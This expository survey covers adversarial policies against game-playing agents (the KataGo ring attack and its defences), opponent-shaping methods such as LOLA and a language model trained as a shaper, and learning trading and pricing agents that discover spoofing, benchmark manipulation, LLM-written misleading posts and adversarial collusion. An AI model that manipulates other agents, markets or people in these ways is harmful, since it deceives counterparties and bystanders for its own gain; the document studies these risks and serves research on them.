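The simplest design freezes the target's decision rule, so the target no longer learns. The manipulator, usually called the attacker in this research, then faces a single-agent problem that any standard reinforcement learning method can work on. It plays the target repeatedly, receiving a reward for winning and a penalty for failing to win, and so moves towards a best response. The result is an *adversarial policy*, a decision rule trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays the game well in general.

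In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by playing old versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps, and the ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An attacker that trained for 20 million steps in the blocker's role won 86%. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

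The runner's inputs include the positions of its opponent's joints. When the researchers replaced these with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of its games against the attacker. The same change made it play worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of the time. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed, which fits the definition of manipulation as feeding the target misleading signals. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

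The method worked less well in a sumo contest, where an attacker that falls over loses at once. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three targets fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against the other two, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did even worse when the robots had simpler four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a target is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its inputs (24 numbers for the humanoids, 15 for the four-legged robots), though two body types are weak evidence for a general rule.

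Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the runner then lost its ability to handle an ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents mostly avoided this. New attackers trained against either retrained runner still won at least as often as the first attacker had, though they had to trip the runner instead of confusing it.

### The attacks on KataGo

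These robots were not especially good at their games, so more skilled ones might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and searches ahead from the current position. It plays better the more positions it searches per move, and at 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players.

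The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it could not inspect the network's weights. It used this access to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. The attacker's own network started out random and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first had it play early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

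The game ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this by tricking KataGo into passing when the computer scoring rules put the attacker ahead. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

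Repeating the procedure against the patched program produced a second attacker with a different method. It coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo but did not save it:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
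|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rates come from 50 games each. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on expensive home hardware. Training this attacker took much more compute than training the first, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs easily beat the attacker that beats KataGo, so no ranking by playing strength can describe all these results. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Its years of wins against ordinary opponents gave little indication of how it would do against one trained to beat it.

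Human players can also use the exploit, and it can work against other Go programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing on a public Go server without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. The attacker itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, but people using the tactic have beaten both. Someone could therefore learn an exploit on a freely available program and try it on a private one.

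The ring attack is arguably closer to playing paper against a habitual rock player than to spoofing. The whole Go board is visible, and the attacker's stones give no false signals. The attacker steers the game into a kind of position that KataGo misevaluates.

### Defences that stopped old attacks but not new ones

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo did little search. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against a new version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

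In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had been trained on ring positions for longer. They then built their own defended version by training an attacker and KataGo in turn against each other for nine rounds. Finally, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which might have learned to judge groups of stones by local features, a method that would fail for large rings. The new program reached the level of top human players.

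New attackers beat all three defences. The results below come from different attackers, so comparing the rows for a single defence does not isolate the effect of search.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
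| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Five of the six results come from variants of the ring attack. The exception is the 91% in the first row, where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. Training that attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had practised against. The attacker that beat it 81% of the time was trained from an early starting point, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Attacks that hold up against deep search now took more computing power to develop, but finding attacks to practise on took 18 times as much computing power as learning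 to resist them.

Human players find the variants of the ring attack much alike and equally easy to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what rings have in common. The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself. A copy has the same weaknesses and so never exploits them.

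### Measuring how exploitable an agent is

An adversarial policy is also a measuring instrument. In a zero-sum game, the *exploitability* of a strategy π is

E(π) = v* − min u(π, σ), over all opposing strategies σ

where u is the strategy's average payoff and v* is the value of the game, the payoff that perfect play guarantees. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, so the player who throws rock half the time has an exploitability of a quarter of the stake, the amount that always throwing paper wins from it.

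A computer can calculate the most an opponent could win against an agent in small games, but not in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating this amount by training an attacker and measuring its winnings. Their attacker combines search with a neural network, and in card games it uses the target's decision rule to infer which cards the target probably holds.

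Such an estimate is only a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more. If the attacker wins nothing, the researcher learns very little, because the target may be strong or the search may have been poor.

Timbers and colleagues give examples of searches that missed much of what could be exploited. Against a poker player that always calls, a very simple weakness, their learned attacker won only 69% of what a perfect opponent would. An older method, built on rules of thumb about poker, won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker won 99% and the older method 65%. In chess, the attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not later ones. They think it never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from, a problem that Wang and colleagues addressed by starting with weak opponents.

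Ordinary matches are an even worse guide to how exploitable an agent is. In a small version of poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable strategy against a weak learned agent. The strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because it is built to avoid being exploited and does not target its opponent's mistakes. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always throws rock.

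Exploitability alone is also a crude measure, because a brilliant chess program with one losing line that an opponent can repeat is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training the attacker needs, and Tseng and colleagues similarly compare the computing power spent on attack and defence. Training an attacker for each target is slow, so researchers have recently looked for faster methods. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker.

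### Steering the other agent's next update

Most of these attacks would fail against a target that keeps learning, but such a target can be steered. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the first methods for doing so, known as LOLA, and tests it mainly on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its version of the game, each player gets −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. An agent's decision rule consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

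Call the two agents' lists of probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and their expected total payoffs V₁ and V₂. An ordinary learner, known as a naive learner in this work, treats the other agent as fixed and moves its own probabilities in whatever direction raises its payoff fastest:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take such a step, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), and tries to raise the payoff that it will get afterwards, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). The size of the other agent's step is η. For small steps, this adds one term to the update:

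θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's decision rule changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's rule would redirect agent 2's next learning step. Their product pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that leads agent 2 to learn to act in ways that benefit agent 1.

Suppose agent 1 is adjusting its probability of cooperating after agent 2 has cooperated. The ordinary gradient pushes this probability down, since defecting earns a higher reward in any one round. But reciprocating makes cooperation more rewarding for agent 2, so agent 2's next update moves it towards cooperating more, which benefits agent 1. If the extra term is large enough, agent 1 learns to reciprocate cooperation.

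Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The LOLA agent did better than its partner, but the partner also did better than it would have against another naive learner, so the LOLA agent steered its partner without exploiting it.

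LOLA looks only one step ahead, and its basic form requires the other agent's exact probabilities. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the other agent's rule from its behaviour. This version cooperated less reliably in a more complex game in which two agents collect coins.

LOLA's assumption that the other agent is naive also leads to poor results when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses a little, but both lose heavily if neither does. LOLA agents learn to drive straight on and wait for the other to swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested a version where a crash scores −100 for each driver, and found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

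### Treating a whole learning run as one game

Lu and colleagues removed the one-step limit by having the shaper play a larger game in which each turn is a complete episode of the original game. At every turn, the shaper chooses a decision rule, the two agents play the episode, and the target then updates its own rule in its usual way. The shaper's score is its total over 100 turns, and ordinary trial-and-error methods can raise that score without any formula for how the target learns. After each run of 100 turns, the target starts again with a new random rule, and the shaper tries to improve its score.

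Against a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned the following plan:

1. It plays tit-for-tat. Cooperation now pays, so the target's updates make it more cooperative.
2. Once the target cooperates often enough, the shaper defects. It collects close to 0 a round while the target gets close to −3, and the target's updates start to reduce its cooperation.
3. The shaper switches to a rule that rewards cooperation again, though on terms that favour the shaper. The target drifts back towards cooperating.
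4. The shaper goes on alternating between the last two steps.

The shaper averaged −0.51 a round and the target −2.14. The target could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, so learning left it worse off. The plan works because the target adjusts gradually, so each time the shaper changes its behaviour, the target spends several updates responding to its old behaviour.

Lu and colleagues also trained a shaper against a faster target, which sees the shaper's next rule in advance and plays the best response to it. Alternation doesn't work against this target, and the shaper instead learned a form of *extortion*, which makes cooperation the target's best response but gives the shaper most of the benefit. The shaper averaged −0.71, still better than the −1 that both players get from steady cooperation.

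The same study shows that an agent can be exploitable even when a search finds no way to exploit it. Foerster and colleagues had tried to exploit LOLA with a more advanced version of itself that anticipates LOLA's updates, and found no gain, though they warned that a broader search might succeed. Lu and colleagues trained their shaper against LOLA with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the shaper got −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which looks like cooperation. When they instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate rules, the shaper exploited LOLA, getting −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

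Commitment also matters, as in Stackelberg games. In chicken, the shaper lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because it had to start with a random rule and LOLA was already driving straight after one update. When Lu and colleagues let the shaper choose its starting rule as well, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

Shapers exploit naive learners but reciprocate when trained with each other, so the ability to steer does most damage when only one side has it. Lu and colleagues first paired each shaper with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other shapers. The shapers settled on something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same contrast.

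In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, the shaper could read the target's exact probabilities. Lu and colleagues removed this advantage in the coin game, where the shaper saw only a record of past play. An agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin was its colour. The shaper scored 44.26 per game and its target −24.62, while two ordinary learners scored 4.25 each. The target had learned to take fewer of the shaper's coins.

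### A language model as the shaper

Lu and colleagues' method uses one network to play and another to direct it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified this to a single network with a memory that lasts from one episode to the next. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a method called ShapeLLM to turn one copy of a small language model into a shaper. ShapeLLM puts that memory into the prompt as a count of past outcomes. They tested it on five games, with five random seeds for each shaping experiment and five or ten for the comparison between ordinary learners. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

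| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, two ordinary learners settle into a pattern where one always swerves, and it can be either one. By driving straight early in training, the shaper made sure the target was always the one that swerved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the target's starting point barely affected the result. Whether it initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, the target ended up scoring between 0.01 and 0.07 a round.

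The most surprising case is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which the shaper wins 1 if both players show the same side of a coin and loses 1 if they differ. After training, both-heads and both-tails were equally common, so the shaper was showing heads about half the time. The target would have broken even by showing only heads or only tails, but it lost 0.99 a round, so its hindsight regret was about 0.99 a round. A learner with low hindsight regret could not keep losing like this, so the result reflects the training method, which does not guarantee low regret, more than it reflects learning agents in general.

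In this game, the researchers also set the target's learning rate to a tenth of the rate they used elsewhere, because two ordinary learners had settled on predictable play at the usual rate. A slow learner may be easier to keep in a losing pattern. The researchers tuned the shaper's settings for each game, and for some of the opponents, but left most of the target's settings at their defaults. This is reasonable for testing whether shaping is possible, but it makes the payoffs a poor guide to what an untuned shaper would achieve.

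The same skill helped or harmed the target depending on what the shaper was rewarded for. The last two rows of the table are the cooperative cases. In the stag hunt, the shaper pursued its ordinary payoff and both players gained. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made cooperation its best outcome. The shaper then taught the target to cooperate, and the target's payoff nearly tripled.

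### How much practice the attackers had

Most of these attackers enjoyed conditions that few real manipulators would have. A frozen target keeps playing the same way however often it loses, and its owner never replaces it. The shaper that Lu and colleagues built could watch its target learn from scratch repeatedly, whereas a trader usually meets a rival's program only once, when it is already running, and loses money on every failed experiment. Training against the strongest targets also took a lot of computation. The humanoid attackers trained in around eight hours on four processor cores, but the ring attack on KataGo took the equivalent of over 2,200 days on a single graphics processor.

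Some of these conditions can also arise outside experiments. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An attacker that obtains a copy of such a system can train against it in private for as long as it likes. The Go player who learned the ring attack from game records needed no access to his opponent's network.

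Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still searching for a weakness, so that they no longer have a frozen target. This should work against an attacker that learns slowly and expects the target to stay the same. But a shaper is trained to expect the updates. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did better against a learner than it could have against a program that always defected.

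## Simulated markets: trading and pricing agents that profit from others' reactions

Unlike the attackers in games, which were rewarded for beating a known opponent, a trading agent is usually rewarded only for profit. It trades in a market with many others and isn't told whose mistakes the profit comes from. Researchers use simulated markets to test whether trading agents learn to manipulate others, because running the test on a real exchange might itself be an offence.

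### How a simulated market works

Such a test needs traders that respond to what the learner does, which a replay of a recorded day's orders cannot provide. ABIDES, an open-source simulator, can provide them as programs. It runs an exchange with an order book, and each program receives market data and sends orders after a delay that depends on its distance from the exchange.

The researcher writes the rules these background traders follow, and those rules affect whether the traders can be manipulated. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, by Wang and Wellman, uses two types. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book, while the others use it to predict prices, so a decoy order can mislead only the second type. The researcher then adds a learner, rewards it for profit, and compares the outcome with a run in which it cannot manipulate. Unlike public market data, which is anonymous, a simulator's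 records show who placed each order and who gained or lost.

### From a ready-made tactic to a discovered one

The early grid model by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues has the manipulative moves built in. From one starting position, a trader needs four honest steps to reach its target holding but only two if it spoofs. Each step carries the same penalty, so a standard planning method given the whole grid selects spoofing. The same study simulated trading over 92-day periods of rising prices, using two American share indexes in place of the contracts. Spoofing returned 7.68% on average, honest trading 6.85%, and buying and holding 5.83%. The gap between spoofing and honest trading is small compared with the standard deviation of their returns, which was about six percentage points for each, and it reflects a market reaction that the researchers assumed.

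*Learning Not to Spoof* leaves the tactic for the agent to find. The market is the one described earlier, with a thousand traders who rely on their own valuations and ten who read the order book. The learner is a Q-learner that observes a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether it has unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It has six possible actions:

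- buy a set amount at once
- place an order to buy slightly below the current price
- sell everything it holds
- cancel its waiting orders
- replace its waiting orders with new ones near the current price
- do nothing

Each of these is innocent by itself. The learner's reward is its realised profit minus a small fee for each message it sends to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days and then traded for ten more.

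With only three actions (buy at once, sell, do nothing), the learner made about $405 a day. With all six, it made between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size the researcher set for its waiting orders. A hand-written spoofing program made $88,985 in the same market. To check whether the learner was spoofing, *Learning Not to Spoof* used a detector trained on the hand-written spoofer's sequences of orders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector gave the learner an average score of 0.755. An honest policy scored 0.000, and a spoofing policy built from the same six actions scored 0.842.

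This is the clearest case in which an agent rewarded only for profit learned to spoof, but the design made spoofing fairly easy to discover. It takes only a short sequence of actions, and one of the six available actions, replacing waiting orders near the current price, accomplishes much of what a spoofer needs to do. The researcher had also confirmed beforehand that spoofing with these actions could be profitable. An agent choosing freely among all possible prices and quantities would have many more strategies to search.

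The comparison with the three-action learner also overstates what spoofing earned, because that learner could not place waiting orders. Another learner, which had all six actions but was penalised in training for behaviour the detector flagged, still made about $20,000 a day.

The simulator's records also show where the money went. The table gives the average profit per trader per day in dollars.

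| | Learner with three actions | Learner with 1,250-share waiting orders | Learner with 2,500-share waiting orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner | 405 | 119,480 | 61,764 |
| Each of nine slower order-book readers | −1,776 | −499,619 | −756,587 |
| The order-book reader nearest the exchange | 2,123 | −73,265 | −214,718 |
| Each of 500 traders comparing price and value | −32 | 1,875 | 3,413 |
| Each of 500 traders bidding at random | 59 | 7,025 | 10,510 |

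A manipulator's profit can be a very poor measure of the harm it does. With 1,250-share orders, the ten order-book readers together lost about $4.57 million a day, but the learner collected only 2.6% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand bystanders, presumably because they were on the other side of most of the bad trades. With 2,500-share orders, the readers' losses rose to about $7 million while the learner's profit fell by almost half. The learner also suffered rare but very large losses, probably when other traders filled its decoy orders.

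### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A trader can also manipulate a market in which it loses money, if it gains more elsewhere. A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as the average price of a day's trades, that other contracts use to determine what they pay. Suppose that 950 units of a commodity trade at 100, and a trader buys another 50 at 102. It overpays by 100 in total, but raises the average price from 100 to 100.1. If it also holds contracts that pay the average price on 10,000 units, it gains 1,000 on them. In real markets too, the volume of contracts that depend on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades that set it.

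*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, presents a simulated market with a hand-written manipulator. The later *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) also uses strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning. One trader held contracts tied to the benchmark, and many background traders had no stake in it. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate the benchmark.

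The manipulator and the traders as a group both did worse in the market itself, but the manipulator's contracts gained more than the traders lost. Shearer and Rauterberg point out that, under natural assumptions, this money comes from whoever holds the other side of the contracts. Those holders may never trade in the manipulated market.

This works without misleading any other trader. The background traders were zero-intelligence, so they drew no conclusions from the order book. The predictable reaction comes from the benchmark's formula, which counts every trade whatever the reason for it. An agent rewarded only for its profit in the market would have no reason to make the losing trades, so the result depends on the contracts that the researchers gave it.

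### A trading agent that can also post

Traders also read signals other than orders, such as social media posts. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learner two outputs, the number of shares to trade and a number between −1 and 1. Software turned the second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and a small language model wrote a social media post about the stock in that mood. The learner's reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what the second number did.

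The target was a simple program that traded about once a minute. It read a sample of recent posts, used another language model to label each as positive, negative or neutral, and bought when the prevailing mood was positive and sold when it was negative. The rest of the market was a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund from five days.

The learner made an average of $533 a day when it could not post and $803 when it could. The target's average loss rose from $17 to $20. Byrd concludes that the learner used its posts to push the target into trades that suited the learner.

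The evidence for this is weak. The learner gained $270 more while the target lost less than $3 more, so almost all the extra profit must have come from trades with the replayed orders, whose owners could not read the posts. The target's trades might have moved prices in the learner's favour, but the reported figures do not show this. The learner's profits also varied widely, with standard deviations above $1,000 for most of the stocks. If the 180 trials in each condition are independent, the $270 difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

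There are other reasons for doubt. The learner added about two posts a minute to a feed that already received at least a hundred, so its influence on the target's reading was probably small. Both figures come from the hour of data the learner had trained on. In an earlier test without the target, its average profit was only $20 on data from later in the day.

The experiment shows how easily someone could build such a system by accident. Connecting a text generator to a profit-seeking trader took one extra output, and the resulting posts could be wrong. One accused other traders of a "pump and dump" (talking up a share in order to sell it) and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that had not happened.

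### Profiting from price impact alone

Buying tends to push a price up and selling tends to push it down, an effect that traders call market impact. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a learner could profit from this effect by itself. Their market contains no other traders, only a formula that stands in for their reactions:

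Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ · sign(vₜ) · |vₜ|^δ + noise

Here Sₜ is the price after step t, vₜ is the amount the agent buys (negative if it sells), and θ and δ determine how the price reacts. The agent trades at Sₜ₋₁ + κvₜ, so larger trades get worse prices, by an amount that depends on κ. The agent has 21 steps and must start and finish holding nothing, so any average profit has to come from its own effect on the price.

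If δ were 1, no such round trip would make money on average with the values of θ and κ used here. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so small trades move the price almost as much as large ones. Twenty purchases of one unit raise the price by 20θ, while a single sale of 20 units lowers it by about 1.35θ. A trader can therefore push the price up with small purchases and then sell everything at once. The extra cost of large trades grows with the square of their size, so only tiny amounts are profitable. By the paper's formula, buying 0.07 units in each of the first 20 steps and selling all 1.4 in the last step earns an average of about 0.0005.

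The learner used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one neural network chooses the size of each trade and another estimates the reward that will follow. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price. After 500 practice runs, it bought for 20 steps and sold in the last one. It too averaged about 0.0005 in tests with moderate or low noise.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared this with a method that used the correct formula but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from simulated trades. With 500 large orders, its estimates were so poor that it lost money on average. With 5,000, it still did worse than the learner at moderate noise, averaging 0.0001, but did better at low noise, averaging 0.0013. A learner may therefore find a manipulative strategy in conditions where an analyst with the right model would not.

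At the highest noise level, which the researchers based on Microsoft's share price, no method made a statistically significant profit over 1,000 tests, not even a strategy calculated from the true formula. Noise does not change the average profit in this model, but it makes the profit hard to detect. Judging by the reported spread of the learner's results, distinguishing an average profit of 0.0005 from zero would take about 29,000 round trips.

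The training reward makes the result harder to interpret. The paper gives the reward for each step as Sₜvₜ − κvₜ², which counts money spent on purchases as income. This encourages the agent to buy at every step, whatever that does to later prices, and the rules then force it to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold for 20 steps instead, which would force it to buy at the end. Both patterns are equally profitable in this model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent learned to profit from moving the price or simply followed the immediate reward until the rules made it stop.

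### A seller that learns its rival's pricing rule

Online sellers also react to one another, and their decision rules can be much simpler than a trader's because they only set prices. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) simulated two firms selling the same product. Each round, both firms see the current prices and choose new ones from a grid of 25. One firm, the rival, uses a fixed rule that it had learned by Q-learning against a similar firm. The researchers took three such rivals, each with its own model of demand, from earlier studies of algorithmic pricing.

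The other firm, the attacker, initially knows nothing about the rival's rule. It proceeds as follows:

1. It tries different prices and records the rival's next price after each pair of current prices. The rule has no random element, so one observation of each pair is enough.
2. It builds a map in which each point is a pair of prices and each arrow leads to a pair that the attacker could bring about next.
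3. It finds the loop on this map with the highest average profit. No other way of moving around the map can earn more in the long run.
4. It moves to that loop and stays there.

There are only 625 pairs of prices, and the attacker finished exploring after at most 1,753 rounds. The rivals had trained for 20,000 to 10 million rounds. The table shows average profits per round, where prices run from 0 to 1 and production costs nothing. Where a cell has two numbers, the rival's profit comes first.

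| How customers choose | Two Q-learners | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buy from the cheaper firm | 0.002, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.600 | 0.300 each |
| All buy from the cheaper firm, but fewer buy at high prices | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.000, 0.243 | 0.091 each |
| Price matters, but so do other things | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255 each |

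When the attacker pursued its own profit, it did much better than a Q-learner in the same position. Rocher and colleagues illustrate the first market by converting its prices into euros for a drug that costs €1 to supply. The rival charges €21, the attacker charges €16, and all 100 buyers choose the attacker, which makes a profit of €1,500. The rival sells nothing, but its rule keeps its price at €21. If both firms had competed fully, the price would have been €1.

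This is exploitation, but arguably not manipulation in the sense used here. Each of the attacker's prices is a real offer that customers can accept, so the rival receives only true information, and its rule responds badly to some of it.

A firm that suddenly sells nothing will probably notice, so Rocher and colleagues let the rival retrain against the attacker, then let the attacker study the new rule. They repeated this for ten rounds. Profits tended to fall for both sides in all three markets. In the first, the attacker did well for a few rounds, and then both firms earned almost nothing. This is one of the few simulations in which the target can adapt, and it shows that the attacker's initial profits may not last.

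### Sharing the profit so that the rival has no reason to react

The attacker can instead choose the loop with the highest joint profit, a strategy the researchers call adversarial collusion. The attacker estimates the rival's profit by assuming that the two firms are alike, so that the rival would earn what the attacker earned when the prices were swapped. In the drug example, both firms now charge €16 and make €750 each. Buyers pay the same as before, but the rival has much less reason to replace its pricing program.

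Both firms earn more than they would under full competition. Compared with a market of two Q-learners, however, the rival gains substantially only in the first market, where the Q-learners earned almost nothing. In the other two markets, the Q-learners had already learned to keep prices high, so the attacker mainly preserves an arrangement that was already profitable. The rival's profit stays at 0.091 in the second market and falls from 0.278 to 0.255 in the third.

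This stability also costs the attacker half of its profit per round in the first market, so sharing is worthwhile only if it lasts more than twice as long as the attack would have, ignoring what the attacker would earn after the rival reacted. The simulation doesn't include an owner who decides when to step in, so it cannot show how long either strategy would last. An owner might step in even when profits are good, because when both sellers charge €16, a rival that cut its price to €15 would take every customer and make €1,400 until the attacker responded.

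In a third strategy, which may be more worrying for the rival, the attacker maximises its own profit while keeping the rival's profit within 0.04 of its previous level. In the third market, the attacker earned 0.360 this way, almost as much as with the unrestricted attack, and the rival earned 0.242. The rival could still discover the attack by comparing its profits with the attacker's, but its own accounts would show only a modest fall.

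With two rivals, the attacker that maximised its own profit again earned much more than either of them. Sharing worked less well in the first market, where the three firms each earned between 0.020 and 0.044, but this was still more than the rivals earned under attack.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated several traders who have private information about an asset and learn separately by Q-learning. The traders learn to trade less aggressively on their information than they would under competition, so the price reveals less of it and each trader earns more. In some conditions, they hold back because trading more aggressively could set off heavier trading by the others. In other conditions, they all learn to be too cautious. None of the traders studies or steers another's rule, whereas in adversarial collusion one firm does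 all the planning and the other just follows its programmed responses.

### How far the results depend on the assumed reactions

Spoofing and misleading posts can be profitable only if someone responds to them. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, only ten of the 1,010 background traders read the order book, and they supplied nearly all of the learner's profits. A run without them would have tested this directly, but the study does not include one. The ten traders also never learned from their losses. A real firm losing half a million dollars a day to the same trick would presumably switch off its program, so the learner's profits are best read as what it could earn before anyone reacted to the losses.

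None of the trading studies has a target that learns to distrust a signal. Byrd proposes replacing the program that reads posts with a learning agent, and measuring how much manipulation it takes for that agent to start ignoring the feed. Similarly, the formula for market impact responds to the thousandth round trip just as it does to the first, whereas real traders might recognise the pattern and sell into the artificial rise. Tsaknaki and colleagues mention an earlier simulation with reacting traders, in which a genetic algorithm found a pump-and-dump pattern by trading against programs that follow price trends.

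Other results depend on advantages the researchers gave the agent. The spoofing learner's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the order-book readers' messages took at least 21 microseconds, over 600 times as long. This speed should have made it easier for the learner to withdraw its decoys before anyone could trade with them, so the same strategy might be much riskier for a slower agent.

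Researchers can also build manipulation into the agents' reward. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) represents manipulation and the habits of small investors by rewarding agents for following price trends and trading a lot. Such a model can show how manipulative traders affect a market, but it provides no evidence that agents rewarded only for profit would become manipulative.

None of these studies tested its learner on a live market, so it is largely unknown how well the strategies would work there. There is better evidence that traders in real markets react in the way these strategies need. *Learning Not to Spoof* cites a study of Korea Exchange data that found widespread spoofing aimed at moving prices, and people would be unlikely to keep spoofing if no one responded.

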